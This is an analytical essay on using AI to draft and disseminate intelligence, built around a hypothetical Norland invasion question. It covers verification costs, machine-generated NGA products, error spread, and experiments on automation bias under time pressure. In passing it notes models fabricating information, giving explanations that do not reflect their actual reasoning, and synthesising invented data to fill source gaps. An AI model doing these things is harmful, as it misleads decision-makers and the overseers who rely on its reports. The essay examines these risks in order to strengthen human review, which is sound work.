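A more basic argument for machine drafting starts from a definition of intelligence as delegation. In *AI and Expertise* (*Studies in Intelligence*, September 2026), William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says that decision-makers hand over their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot do the work themselves. A policymaker cannot attend another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at an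 enemy's missiles.

On this definition, the national security adviser has already delegated the Norland question once. An analyst who gives part of it to software delegates it again, and the adviser may not mind what wrote the paragraphs if the judgement is sound. But the adviser has to trust the analyst because she has no time to read hundreds of reports before Wednesday, whereas the analyst can open any report behind the draft. The analyst's delegation is safe only to the extent that she does so.

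The definition alone does not settle which tasks to hand over. In a framework for delegating work to AI agents, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, researchers at Google DeepMind propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome. They would split tasks that are too subjective, expensive or complex to verify into smaller ones. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, a blog post about agents in general, applies a similar test to cost and recommends handing over work that costs far less to check than to produce.

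The question "Will Norland invade?" fails the DeepMind test because nobody can verify an answer by Wednesday. An analyst can split it into questions that pass, such as which units have moved, whether any report mentions blood supplies, and whom the colonel told that the troops were going home. The analyst can check each answer against a report or an image. Someone must then combine the answers into a likelihood, and no document can confirm that "unlikely" is the right word. By this test, key judgements should be among the last things an agency delegates, yet Ellis included them among the co-workers' duties.

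Supporters can reply that a key judgement is only a sentence or two, and that an analyst who has followed Norland for ten years can quickly assess it from her own knowledge. That is reasonable for an experienced analyst who formed a view before opening the draft, but weak for a newcomer or anyone who read the AI's conclusion first.

### One draft from retrieval to signature

Press accounts of Ellis's speech describe the co-workers' duties but no order of work. For the Norland paper, it might go as follows.

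The analyst writes down her own rough estimate of the likelihood, then enters the adviser's question and its sub-questions. The tool searches the reports she has clearance to read and writes a draft from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. SCSP notes that retrieval makes a model less likely to produce a false answer from the patterns in its training data. Suppose 900 reports mention Norland this month and the tool retrieves 60. Before reading the draft, the analyst checks the list of retrieved reports, sees nothing about the railways and searches again.

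The tool produces two pages with 40 factual claims, each linked to a passage in a report. The analyst opens the passages, restores a caveat the tool had left out, and marks a sentence as an assumption where the tool had presented it as fact.

The tool then compares the text with the nine tradecraft standards. It can detect that a sentence contains both a likelihood and a confidence level, or that the paper offers no explanation other than an exercise. It is much less able to judge whether the paper considers an alternative seriously or only mentions it. The Cipher Brief, arguing for reform of the standards, warns that tradecraft can become "performative". A tool that treated the standards as a checklist would encourage this, because analysts would learn what passes.

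The analyst then sets the draft aside and looks for reports that would make an invasion likely if they were true. She decides on the final judgement and writes the explanation of her confidence herself, because it depends on how much she trusts the sources.

When the paper goes to other agencies and to editors, they need more than the text. Daniel Suitor, a former US government targeting analyst, lists what should go with it in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*:

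- the customer's original question and the gaps that remain;
- the origin, handling restrictions and known limits of the sources;
- the evidence for and against the judgement, with the assumptions made;
- the earlier judgements on the subject and the questions still open;
- a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected.

Suitor works for Legion Intelligence, which has a commercial interest in such systems, but the record of the analyst's review would be useful whoever supplied the software. If it shows that the analyst accepted all 40 claims in four minutes, an editor knows to check them again.

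Finally, she signs. Her signature should mean that she has examined the evidence and accepts the judgement, regardless of who is legally responsible for a mistake. Signing also assumes that the text is finished. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. If software revised the Norland paper after every new report, the adviser might read a version that the analyst had never seen. An agency would have to attach each signature to one version and send any changed judgement back to her.

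### What a citation can confirm

Suppose the draft states that "Norland has not recalled its reservists" and cites an embassy cable. A reviewer with access can check within a minute or two whether the cable exists and contains the statement. She may find that the cable's wording, "no general recall as of Saturday", is narrower. McMahon's proposed citation rules would help expose this kind of error.

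The citation cannot confirm that the embassy was right. A second citation cannot show that the two reports are independent, since both might come from the same colonel. Neither would lead the reviewer to an intercept from Sunday in which a railway official arranges trains for reservist engineers. If the tool failed to retrieve that intercept or left it out, the paper could mislead the adviser about the most important fact in it even if all 40 citations were accurate.

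Suitor describes an analyst who pastes the body of a report into an AI system, without its context, and asks for a synthesis. She knows what she left out, but the reviewer who receives the synthesis does not. In a report on Norland, the missing part might be a header warning that the source had heard everything second-hand.

Reviewers had this problem before AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished document usually leaves out the hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. It proposes AI as a remedy, because tools can log each step for others to search and audit. For the Norland paper, a log could hold the search terms, the 60 retrieved reports and the 25 that the draft never cited. If the railway intercept is among the 25, a reviewer can find it quickly. If the search missed it, she has only the search terms and must work out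 which one was missing.

A separate search for contrary evidence is therefore more useful than checking the citations again. CSIS proposed using AI to find reports that analysts had missed or discounted. The search will work best if it uses fresh wording and someone other than the drafter directs it. Even then, finding nothing offers little reassurance when the other side is hiding its preparations.

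When nobody can reconstruct how a model reached a finding, SCSP suggests that agencies might treat the AI as they would a human source, by assessing its past performance, spot-checking a random selection of its inputs and looking for corroboration elsewhere. Three former intelligence officers develop the comparison in The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*. Two of them had run well-placed agents whose reports held up for months. But the agents had been filling gaps with inferences that matched what their handlers seemed to want, and parts of the reporting were wrong. The officers would ask how a model has performed on the specific task, where it tends to fabricate information, how current it is, and whether it indicates when it lacks the information to answer.

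Comparing a model to a human source raises good questions, but it can mislead an analyst in two ways. First, an agent in Norland's general staff adds new evidence, while a model that has read the existing reports only rearranges them, so an analyst who counts its conclusion as one more source counts those reports twice. Second, a track record takes time to build, and an agency that replaces its model every year will keep judging the new model by the old one's record.

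### Thirty minutes to check forty claims

A short deadline limits how much an analyst can check. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 40 claims in the Norland draft has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that checking one takes 3 minutes. Checking all 40 would take two hours, but the analyst has 30 minutes, so she checks 10. Even if she spots every error in those 10, there is about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one of the other 30 claims is wrong.

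Some errors matter more than others. Suppose the key judgement rests on 8 of the 40 claims, such as those about reservists, ammunition and blood supplies, and the rest are background. The result then depends on which claims the analyst checks.

| What the analyst checks | Time | Chance that any error remains | Chance that an error remains in the 8 crucial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 87% | 34% |
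| 10 claims at random | 30 minutes | 79% | 26% |
| The 8 crucial claims and 2 others | 30 minutes | 79% | 0% |
| All 40 claims | 120 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the right claims to check leaves the remaining errors where they do less harm, but it doesn't reduce their number, because 30 claims still go unchecked. To find the crucial claims, the analyst can imagine removing each one and ask whether the key judgement would change. She should do this herself, because if a tool gets the argument wrong, it will also misidentify the crucial claims.

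The zero figures hold only if she catches every error in the claims she checks. If she catches four in five, the chance that an error remains in the 8 crucial claims is about 8 per cent, still far below 26 per cent.

Treating the errors as independent is another simplification. If the tool has misread one cable and used it for six claims, all six are wrong. Checking one of them could expose the rest if she then looks for other uses of the cable. The calculation also leaves out the missing railway intercept, because a report that the draft omits is not one of its 40 claims.

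### Whether checking saves any time

Critics of machine drafting object that an analyst who checks a draft properly might as well have written it. To confirm a claim, she has to read the report behind it, and reading the reports is most of the work of writing an assessment. If she writes the assessment herself, she knows the sources by the time she finishes.

Whether the objection holds depends on how long each check takes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that writing the Norland paper unaided takes four hours. With AI, the analyst spends 10 minutes obtaining a draft, 30 minutes repairing it and 3 minutes on each of 40 checks. The total is two hours and 40 minutes, which saves her an hour and 20 minutes. At 5 minutes a check, she saves no time. At 6 minutes, perhaps because the reports are long or in a language she reads slowly, she takes 40 minutes longer than she would have unaided.

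Supporters answer that an agency can shorten each check by linking a claim to the exact passage instead of to a 30-page report. It can also use Bradshaw's test to decide what AI drafts, giving it the order of battle (a list of units and their strengths) and leaving the paragraph on Norland's intentions to the analyst. A second program can compare each claim with its cited passage and flag the doubtful ones for her to check first, though it may share the first program's blind spots. Supporters add that papers written entirely by people also need checking, and that agencies already pay for this.

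These answers make a saving plausible, but there appears to be no public measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much time AI saves in drafting intelligence. ExecutiveBiz cites Suitor's remark that CIA analysts now triage information faster, but it gives no figure, and triage is a different task from drafting. SCSP hoped to save hours in editing but did not measure the saving.

An agency could test whether a drafting tool saves time without making assessments worse by assigning similar questions at random to analysts with and without the tool. It should time the work up to the signature instead of to the first draft, and have independent reviewers count the errors and missed reports in both sets of papers. Without that count, an office might record a large time saving because its analysts had stopped opening the sources.

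## The view that some intelligence can reach its users without an analyst

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the agency was sending out intelligence that no person had worked on. The NGA produces geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, which is mostly what analysts can learn from satellite pictures and maps. Each of these products has a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT", according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Whitworth's announcement is the clearest public example of the most permissive view, that an agency can release some products without anyone checking or signing them.

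### What the NGA's label tells its readers

Exploitation means working out what an image shows, and dissemination means sending the result to readers. A person or a machine can do either step, and the NGA's label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine performed. In the Norland case, there are four possibilities.

| Who reads the image | Who sends the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | She counts 62 tanks near the border and sends the figure to the Norland desk. |
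| Analyst | Machine | She counts the tanks, and software sends her figure to everyone who follows the border. |
| Machine | Analyst | Software counts the tanks, and she looks at the image before releasing the figure. |
| Machine | Machine | Software counts the tanks and sends out the figure at 3 a.m. |

Whitworth's description of the products as "100 percent machine-generated" fits only the last row. Software may send an analyst's figure to the wrong people, but the analyst has at least looked at the tanks.

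An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software also writes the label, using information attached to the product. The agency has not released the template or its full wording. Whitworth said readers such as combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president need to know about the machine's role so they can judge the risk and ask questions. Someone at the NGA therefore has to be on duty to answer them, and that person will not have opened the image before a commander calls.

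The label, as Whitworth described it, shows how the agency made a product but not how often such products are wrong. A commander may learn that software counted the tanks but not whether it misses one in fifty or one in five. A separate NGA pilot to accredit image-reading models could help. Whitworth described the pilot, which has four levels, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public conversation from late 2024. The first level covers documentation and staff training, the second adds the data used to build the model, and the third compares the model's outputs with its inputs. He did not expect any model to reach the fourth for a while. If the label gave the model's level, the commander would know whether anyone had examined its results.

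Whitworth also said that a person may still need to check the machine's work in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Targeting includes telling combatants from civilians. Warning means establishing what is normal at a place, spotting changes and predicting what comes next. Safety of navigation covers the charts and reference systems that ships and aircraft rely on. Whitworth had told the Council on Foreign Relations that these three tasks summed up the agency's mission, so if every product that served them needed a human check, little would be left to automate. The agency does not appear to have published a rule, but since he said only that a check "may" be needed, it perhaps decides according to what a reader could do with a particular product.

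A year later, analysts were still part of the NGA's ordinary work. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker explains that software examines images first and helps analysts choose which ones to open. Analysts then work out what the images mean, and the agency feeds their observations back into its AI systems. Products released without an analyst don't generate this corrective feedback. The more of them the NGA releases, the more it will need analysts to check samples, or its models will stop learning from people.

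### The CIA's autonomous report

Much less is public about the intelligence report that the CIA's Michael Ellis announced in April 2026. Defense One wrote that the agency had used AI to generate a report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico story, called it the agency's first "fully autonomous" report. Semafor said that AI had written it without human involvement and that it "may be" the first such report anywhere.

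The differences between these descriptions matter because an officer might have edited a report that AI generated, and an autonomous report might still have begun with an officer's question. All three accounts omit the report's subject and readers, whether anyone reviewed it before or after release, and whether it was accurate.

The CIA's machine-written report may not have been an assessment. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), written by a technologist who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits agents and passes on what they report. A different directorate writes assessments. If the writer is right, the software may have turned an agent's message into a standard raw report, which requires far less judgement than deciding whether Norland will invade. The press accounts do not confirm this detail. The announcement shows that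 the CIA is willing to let a machine complete a report, but not how good the report was.

### Proposals for a different kind of intelligence service

Two articles by current and former CIA officers make a broader case for change. In *Emergent Intelligence*, published in December 2025, Rachel Grunspan, Jessica Smith and Elizabeth VanderVeen argue that the intelligence cycle is too slow for today's volume of data. They would replace it with teams of people and AI systems that share information continuously, and expect this to happen in three phases.

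1. **Laying the foundation.** AI takes over repetitive tasks and processes large datasets, while officers supervise it and verify its outputs.
2. **Collaboration.** AI combines many kinds of data and adapts to changing conditions. Officers guide its hypotheses and question its results.
3. **Strategic architecting.** AI monitors world events, develops strategies and looks for chances to influence adversaries. Officers concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

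The teams could act within their mission without asking superiors, and AI would direct information to whoever needed it. This would extend automatic dissemination from satellite images to all kinds of intelligence. People would still make the final decisions in the third phase, so the proposal mostly moves them from handling each item ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop").

The second phase, in which AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps" between sources, carries a less obvious risk. On Norland, the largest gap is the lack of any source in the general staff. A system that filled it with invented but plausible data would hide the weakness that the analyst has to explain to the adviser. The agency would have to mark every synthetic item and prevent other tools from treating it as a report. The article acknowledges that its ideas depend on substantial advances in AI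 and describes no trial of them.

William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, makes the other proposal in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He argues that generative AI is increasing the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands. He divides software-defined intelligence into six components and proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about. His earlier article, *Agile Analysis*, warned that American intelligence analysis could become obsolete and outlined a seven-step process in which analysts and collection specialists would work with data engineers and software developers.

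The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to deliver intelligence faster and in more useful forms, but supporters need to look at individual tasks to determine which products an agency can safely send out without an analyst reading them first.

### Volume and speed

SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*, the programme for the event where Ellis spoke, states that agencies are collecting intelligence faster than human analysts can process it. Suppose satellites photograph 5,000 airfields and ports a day, and an analyst needs six minutes to count what is in each picture. The counting alone would take 500 hours, the full working day of more than 60 analysts. If the agency cannot spare them, no one will examine most of the pictures, and a machine's count with a known error rate may be much better than no count.

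Commercial suppliers already do some of this work. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract to detect aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars at many sites, with results due within hours of each image. A separate company helps validate the models. An NGA official said 85 to 90 per cent of the contracts awarded so far under the same programme use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

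Software can also find things that people miss. Fortune's *US intelligence agencies using generative AI 3 years ChatGPT was released* (2024) describes an earlier project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking that identified twice as many companies as human analysts working alone, and 400 per cent more people. These figures are impressive only if most of the additional companies and people were correctly identified.

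More output can also create a new bottleneck. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that agencies are now limited by their ability to decide what matters, combine evidence from different sources and apply judgement in time, rather than by what they can collect or analyse. If the national security adviser received 5,000 accurate counts in one day, she would have to do this work herself. Automatic release makes more sense for readers with a narrow use for each item, such as an officer who tracks ships in one port, or for the analysts who will write the assessment.

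Speed matters most when a warning loses its value within minutes. Suppose Norland fires a missile that will reach Estmark's capital in seven minutes. If a watch officer takes three minutes to check the alert, people there have four minutes to find shelter. Sending the alert automatically gives them all seven minutes, and a false alarm would frighten them and send them to the basement needlessly. Sending the same unchecked alert to a general who might strike back is far more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war. An agency could reasonably automate the public alert and still require a person to confirm the warning before it goes to the general.

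Few warnings are this urgent, and people can sometimes act quickly too. In a 2024 speech published by NGA, Whitworth said that staff in its operations centre gave spoken notifications within seconds or minutes, without waiting for its leaders' approval. An agency should measure how long the human check takes before removing it. The adviser can wait two days for an answer about Norland, so getting it three minutes sooner would not help her.

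Faster processing also does not show that the results are accurate. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth reported that the delay in running images through the NGA's models had improved by 80 per cent in a year, and called this speed the best measure of progress. In the same interview, he described warning and positive identification as a "no-fail mission". The error rate matters more than speed for that mission.

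### Counting aircraft and judging intent

An agency can find the error rate only if it can compare the software's answers with the truth. It can do this for counts of aircraft on an airfield. Analysts can count the aircraft in a random sample of the same pictures, or the agency can test the software on pictures of its own bases, where it knows what was parked outside.

The test has to check individual aircraft as well as the total. Suppose an airfield has 40 aircraft and the software counts 38. The total is off by only 2, but the software may have found 36 of the aircraft, missed 4 and mistaken 2 fuel trucks for aircraft. It would then have found 90 per cent of the aircraft (36 of 40), and about 95 per cent of its detections would be right (36 of 38). A commander worried about a surprise attack will care more about the missed aircraft, while one choosing targets will care more about the trucks.

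Mapping is similar. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* describes the agency's March 2026 search for a system that could identify buildings, roads and terrain features from imagery and maps. Surveyors or newer images can confirm whether a road exists. Judgements of a leader's intent are much harder to score, as a comparison of four tasks shows.

| Machine output | How an agency could score it | When it would know |
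|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft on an airfield | Have analysts count a sample of the same pictures | The same day |
| New roads on a map | Compare the map with a survey or a newer picture | Days to months |
| Unusual activity at a depot | Check the change against past activity, which leaves its meaning open | Hours to days |
| Norland's leader intends to invade | Wait to see what he does, or obtain private records | Weeks, years or never |

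Norland's leader may not have made up his mind on Monday, so there may be no correct answer yet. If he does plan to invade, a good warning can also look wrong because it helps prevent the invasion. Estmark might mobilise because of the assessment, and the leader might then send his tanks home. The record would show a predicted invasion that never happened, although the warning had been right and useful.

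There are also too few crises to measure precisely how well software judges them. If software is right about 1,600 of 2,000 airfield pictures, its true accuracy probably lies between 78 and 82 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If it is right about 8 of 10 border crises, the same calculation gives a range of about 44 to 97 per cent, so the result could reflect excellent judgement or guessing. Even this range may be too narrow, because crises differ from one another much more than airfield pictures do.

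The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team, proposes keeping a permanent record of analysts' judgements and scoring them as events unfold. One scoring method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst who gives an invasion a 30 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, and lower scores are better. A single score shows very little, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. An agency could learn something from hundreds of such forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether Norland will recall its reservists by Friday.

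The same practitioners would let customers question the latest analysis at any time through a chat system, with updates as frequent as prices on a trading desk. They would still leave the judgement to people, arguing that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not describe what produced its answer, which makes its mistakes hard to trace. This resembles the row of the NGA's matrix in which a person does the analysis and a machine delivers it. A customer can get an answer at midnight without waking an analyst, provided the system repeats what the analyst recorded and does not extend it to a question the analyst never considered.

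Supporters of automation can fairly point out that agencies rarely score human analysts' judgements of intent either, but this does not supply the missing evidence of how well machines judge intent.

Warning of an attack involves both counting and judging intent. Software can report that a depot near the border held 60 vehicles yesterday and 210 today, and an agency can check whether those counts are accurate. It cannot check in the same way whether the vehicles are about to invade. The agency could therefore send users the change in numbers automatically and leave an analyst to judge what it means. It would still have to keep testing the software, because a detector that works in July may fail in snow or when the other country starts hiding its vehicles under nets.

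### Errors that spread before anyone sees them

Suppose that at 3 a.m. software misidentifies a row of snow-covered fuel trucks as bombers and reports 24 bombers at a Norland base that usually has four. The alert reaches a dozen headquarters, and two of them quote it in their morning summaries. A tool on the Norland desk then summarises those summaries. When the analyst arrives, she finds what look like three separate reports. By the time someone corrects the original at nine o'clock, one commander has already moved his aircraft, and the copies remain uncorrected.

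Human analysts also spread errors. Many people worked on the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and it was still wrong, but its readers and reviewers had a chance to object, and two agencies did. Nobody can object to an automatic alert before the first reader acts on it.

An agency could hold back any result that differs sharply from the usual pattern. This would have stopped the false report of 24 bombers. It would also delay a true report, which might be the most important alert of the year, because a detector's worst errors and a real surprise can look the same. The delay need only last until a watch officer opens the picture. Routine counts could still go out automatically.

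Checking a sample after release also helps, though mainly with faults that affect many items. Suppose the system sends out 1,000 items a day, of which 10 are wrong for unrelated reasons, and staff check 50 at random. On average they will find one error every two days. If snow makes 100 items wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is less than 1 per cent, so staff will almost certainly discover the problem that day. The agency then needs to know who received the faulty items. If every copy carries the original alert's identifier, software can find the copies and send a correction.

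Labels can limit the damage if readers take them seriously. Disclosing the machine's role is also relevant to the duty to notify recipients in ICD 505, the US intelligence directive on AI. But a label added at the first step must be repeated in every later summary. If the morning summary includes "24 bombers" but omits "machine-generated", the analyst will not know that nobody looked at the picture.

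### Informing policy and advocating it

*Emergent Intelligence* proposes that agencies use continuous machine support to shape what adversaries do as well as describe it, through subtle interventions whose effects they would keep assessing. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, raises a different objection, that this could turn intelligence into advocacy. He cites US guidance that intelligence should inform decisions without recommending policy, and the rule in ICD 203 that analysts must not shape their work to advocate a policy. He welcomes AI that improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty and tests assumptions, but worries that it will become a reason to redefine intelligence as a means of intervention.

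In the Norland case, a system might propose leaking photographs of the field hospitals to show Norland's leaders that other governments are watching. The White House approves, and the same system then assesses whether the leak worked. If two battalions leave the border, it may attribute their departure to the leak, although they were due to rotate home anyway. The system's next assessment of Norland then depends partly on its evaluation of its own plan, which can introduce bias without anyone intending it.

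A less dramatic version could arise without a covert operation. *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests that customers' questions should help set analysts' priorities. If the adviser favours sanctions and asks about them ten times a day, a continuous service will give her more and more material on sanctions. Each answer may be accurate, but evidence that Norland would respond better to talks gets less attention.

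Supporters can reply that intelligence services have long run operations as well as analysis, that customers have always influenced what analysts work on, and that Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen leave ethical oversight and final decisions to people. These replies would be more convincing if the proposal kept analysis and operations apart, but it favours unified data and teams that both analyse events and design influence operations. An agency could adopt the faster analysis and still separate the two functions. It would assign the assessment of any operation to analysts and tools that had no role in proposing it, and reserve some of their time for questions that no customer has asked.

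## Do people catch machine errors when time is short

All three views depend on someone noticing when the machine is wrong. The Norland analyst has to find the false claim in a draft, and a watch officer has to see that the machine has labelled 24 fuel trucks as bombers. An agency that sends alerts automatically still relies on staff to check samples. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking for decades, mostly in cockpits, clinics and laboratories. In their experiments, people accept many wrong answers from machines even without a deadline, and a deadline often makes them rely on the machine more. Relying on it more may still improve their results, because the machine is often better than a hurried person working alone.

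### Early evidence from cockpits and clinics

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, so volunteers who trusted it could make both omission and commission errors. The volunteers without the computer did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students, and the half who flew with the aid had a far lower response rate than the half who had only their instruments.

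Professionals make errors similar to those of students in a basic simulator, who have little experience and nothing at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. If analysts do the same, the Norland analyst could sincerely tell an editor that she had checked a claim against an intercept when she had only read the claim.

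Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains such lapses by how people divide their attention. People become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete with it, because they shift their attention to the tasks that aren't automated. The review found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. An analyst who checks an AI draft while answering the adviser's questions and editing a map has competing tasks of this kind, even if her deadline is a day away.

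Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the evidence on automation bias in medicine in 2012. They preferred to measure it by negative consultations, in which a doctor reaches the right answer alone, then changes it after seeing wrong advice from a computer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the studies in the review found negative consultation rates of 6 to 11 per cent. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, as such estimates usually are, a doctor who would have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would be wrong in about 25.

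### Experiments that shorten the time

In an earlier study, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the same team (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without help, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on some of the others.

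On average, the AI reduced the error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had one.

The participants also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they had a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap between the final estimate and the AI's. A person who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without a countdown to 0.55 with one.

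The researchers then counted mistakes by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant moved to the other side of that threshold to agree with the model. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a wrong answer. The other 38, about 7 per cent of the estimates, were negative consultations, in which the participant gave up a right answer for a wrong one. These were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each.

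Their errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. However, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

The 7 per cent is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among the AI's wrong answers must be higher. But people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes change their answer even without AI. Everyone in the study worked without AI first and with it second. Because no group judged the images twice without AI, we can't tell how many of the 67 switches were ordinary inconsistency.

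In their 2026 analysis of the same data, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced participants' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under the countdown. Participants with more professional experience relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an editor should not take an analyst's confidence in an AI-assisted paper as a sign that she has checked it.

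A larger experiment found a stronger effect of time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), online volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Everything they needed was on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, with a short reason each time. The researchers defined overreliance as how often a volunteer gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was second-best or wrong.

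In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase overreliance when the AI's advice came first. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast once it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If analysts behave the same way, one who returns from a month in a crisis cell may keep skimming her sources when she no longer needs to.

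The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers. In the results below, choosing a second-best medicine counts as half a correct answer.

| What the volunteer saw | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
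| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI advice before answering | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41 to 59 per cent, but accuracy hardly fell, whereas it fell much more among volunteers without AI. Hurried people with AI caught fewer of its mistakes but still did far better than hurried people without it, because the AI alone would have scored 70 per cent and hurried people alone about 51. An agency that tracked only the average accuracy of its papers would therefore see little wrong. It would have to count the AI's errors separately to find that its analysts were missing more of them.

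An automated aid can also make people perform worse. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray of a bag. They uncovered the image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. In half the trials, a red or green circle first showed whether an automated detector, which was right 85 per cent of the time, had found a weapon. People detected weapons less well with five seconds than with ten, and they searched less of the bags that contained no weapon. Overall, they performed worse with the detector than without it. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to the detector's moderate reliability, and warn that even a highly reliable aid may not help people who already perform as well as it does.

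### When review improves on the machine

Three numbers determine whether a reviewer makes a machine's answers more accurate. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right, *a* the probability that the reviewer keeps a right answer, and *d* the probability that she corrects a wrong one. The accuracy after review is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where the first term covers the right answers she leaves alone and the second covers the wrong answers she puts right. The machine alone would have scored *p*, so review helps only if

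(1 − *p*)*d* > *p*(1 − *a*)

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right (*p* = 0.9). A reviewer who keeps 97 per cent of the right answers (*a* = 0.97) spoils 27. If she corrects 30 of the 100 errors (*d* = 0.3), accuracy rises from 90 to 90.3 per cent. If she corrects only 10 (*d* = 0.1), it falls to 88.3 per cent. She has to correct 27 of the errors to break even.

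The more accurate a machine is, the more accurate its reviewer must be to improve on its answers, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer could change to wrong ones.

| Machine's accuracy | Share of errors a reviewer must correct to break even, if she keeps 97% of right answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | Impossible |

If a machine is more than about 97.1 per cent accurate, even a reviewer who corrected all its errors would make the results less accurate if she also changed 3 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

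In the earlier example of the Norland draft, 95 per cent of the 40 claims were right. If the analyst spoiled 3 per cent of the right claims, she would have to correct more than half of the wrong ones to break even. But she is unlikely to spoil that many claims of this kind, because an analyst who opens the cited cable will rarely turn a true statement about reservists into a false one. If she keeps 99.9 per cent of the right claims, she breaks even by correcting only 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Human review of sourced facts is therefore almost always worthwhile for accuracy.

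The key judgement is different because she has no document to check it against. She can reject a correct "unlikely" as easily as an incorrect one, so *a* may be well below 97 per cent. Nobody knows *p* either, since agencies have too few scored judgements of intent. An agency cannot use the formula to determine whether its analysts improve a machine's judgement of Norland's intentions until it has measured *a* and *p*.

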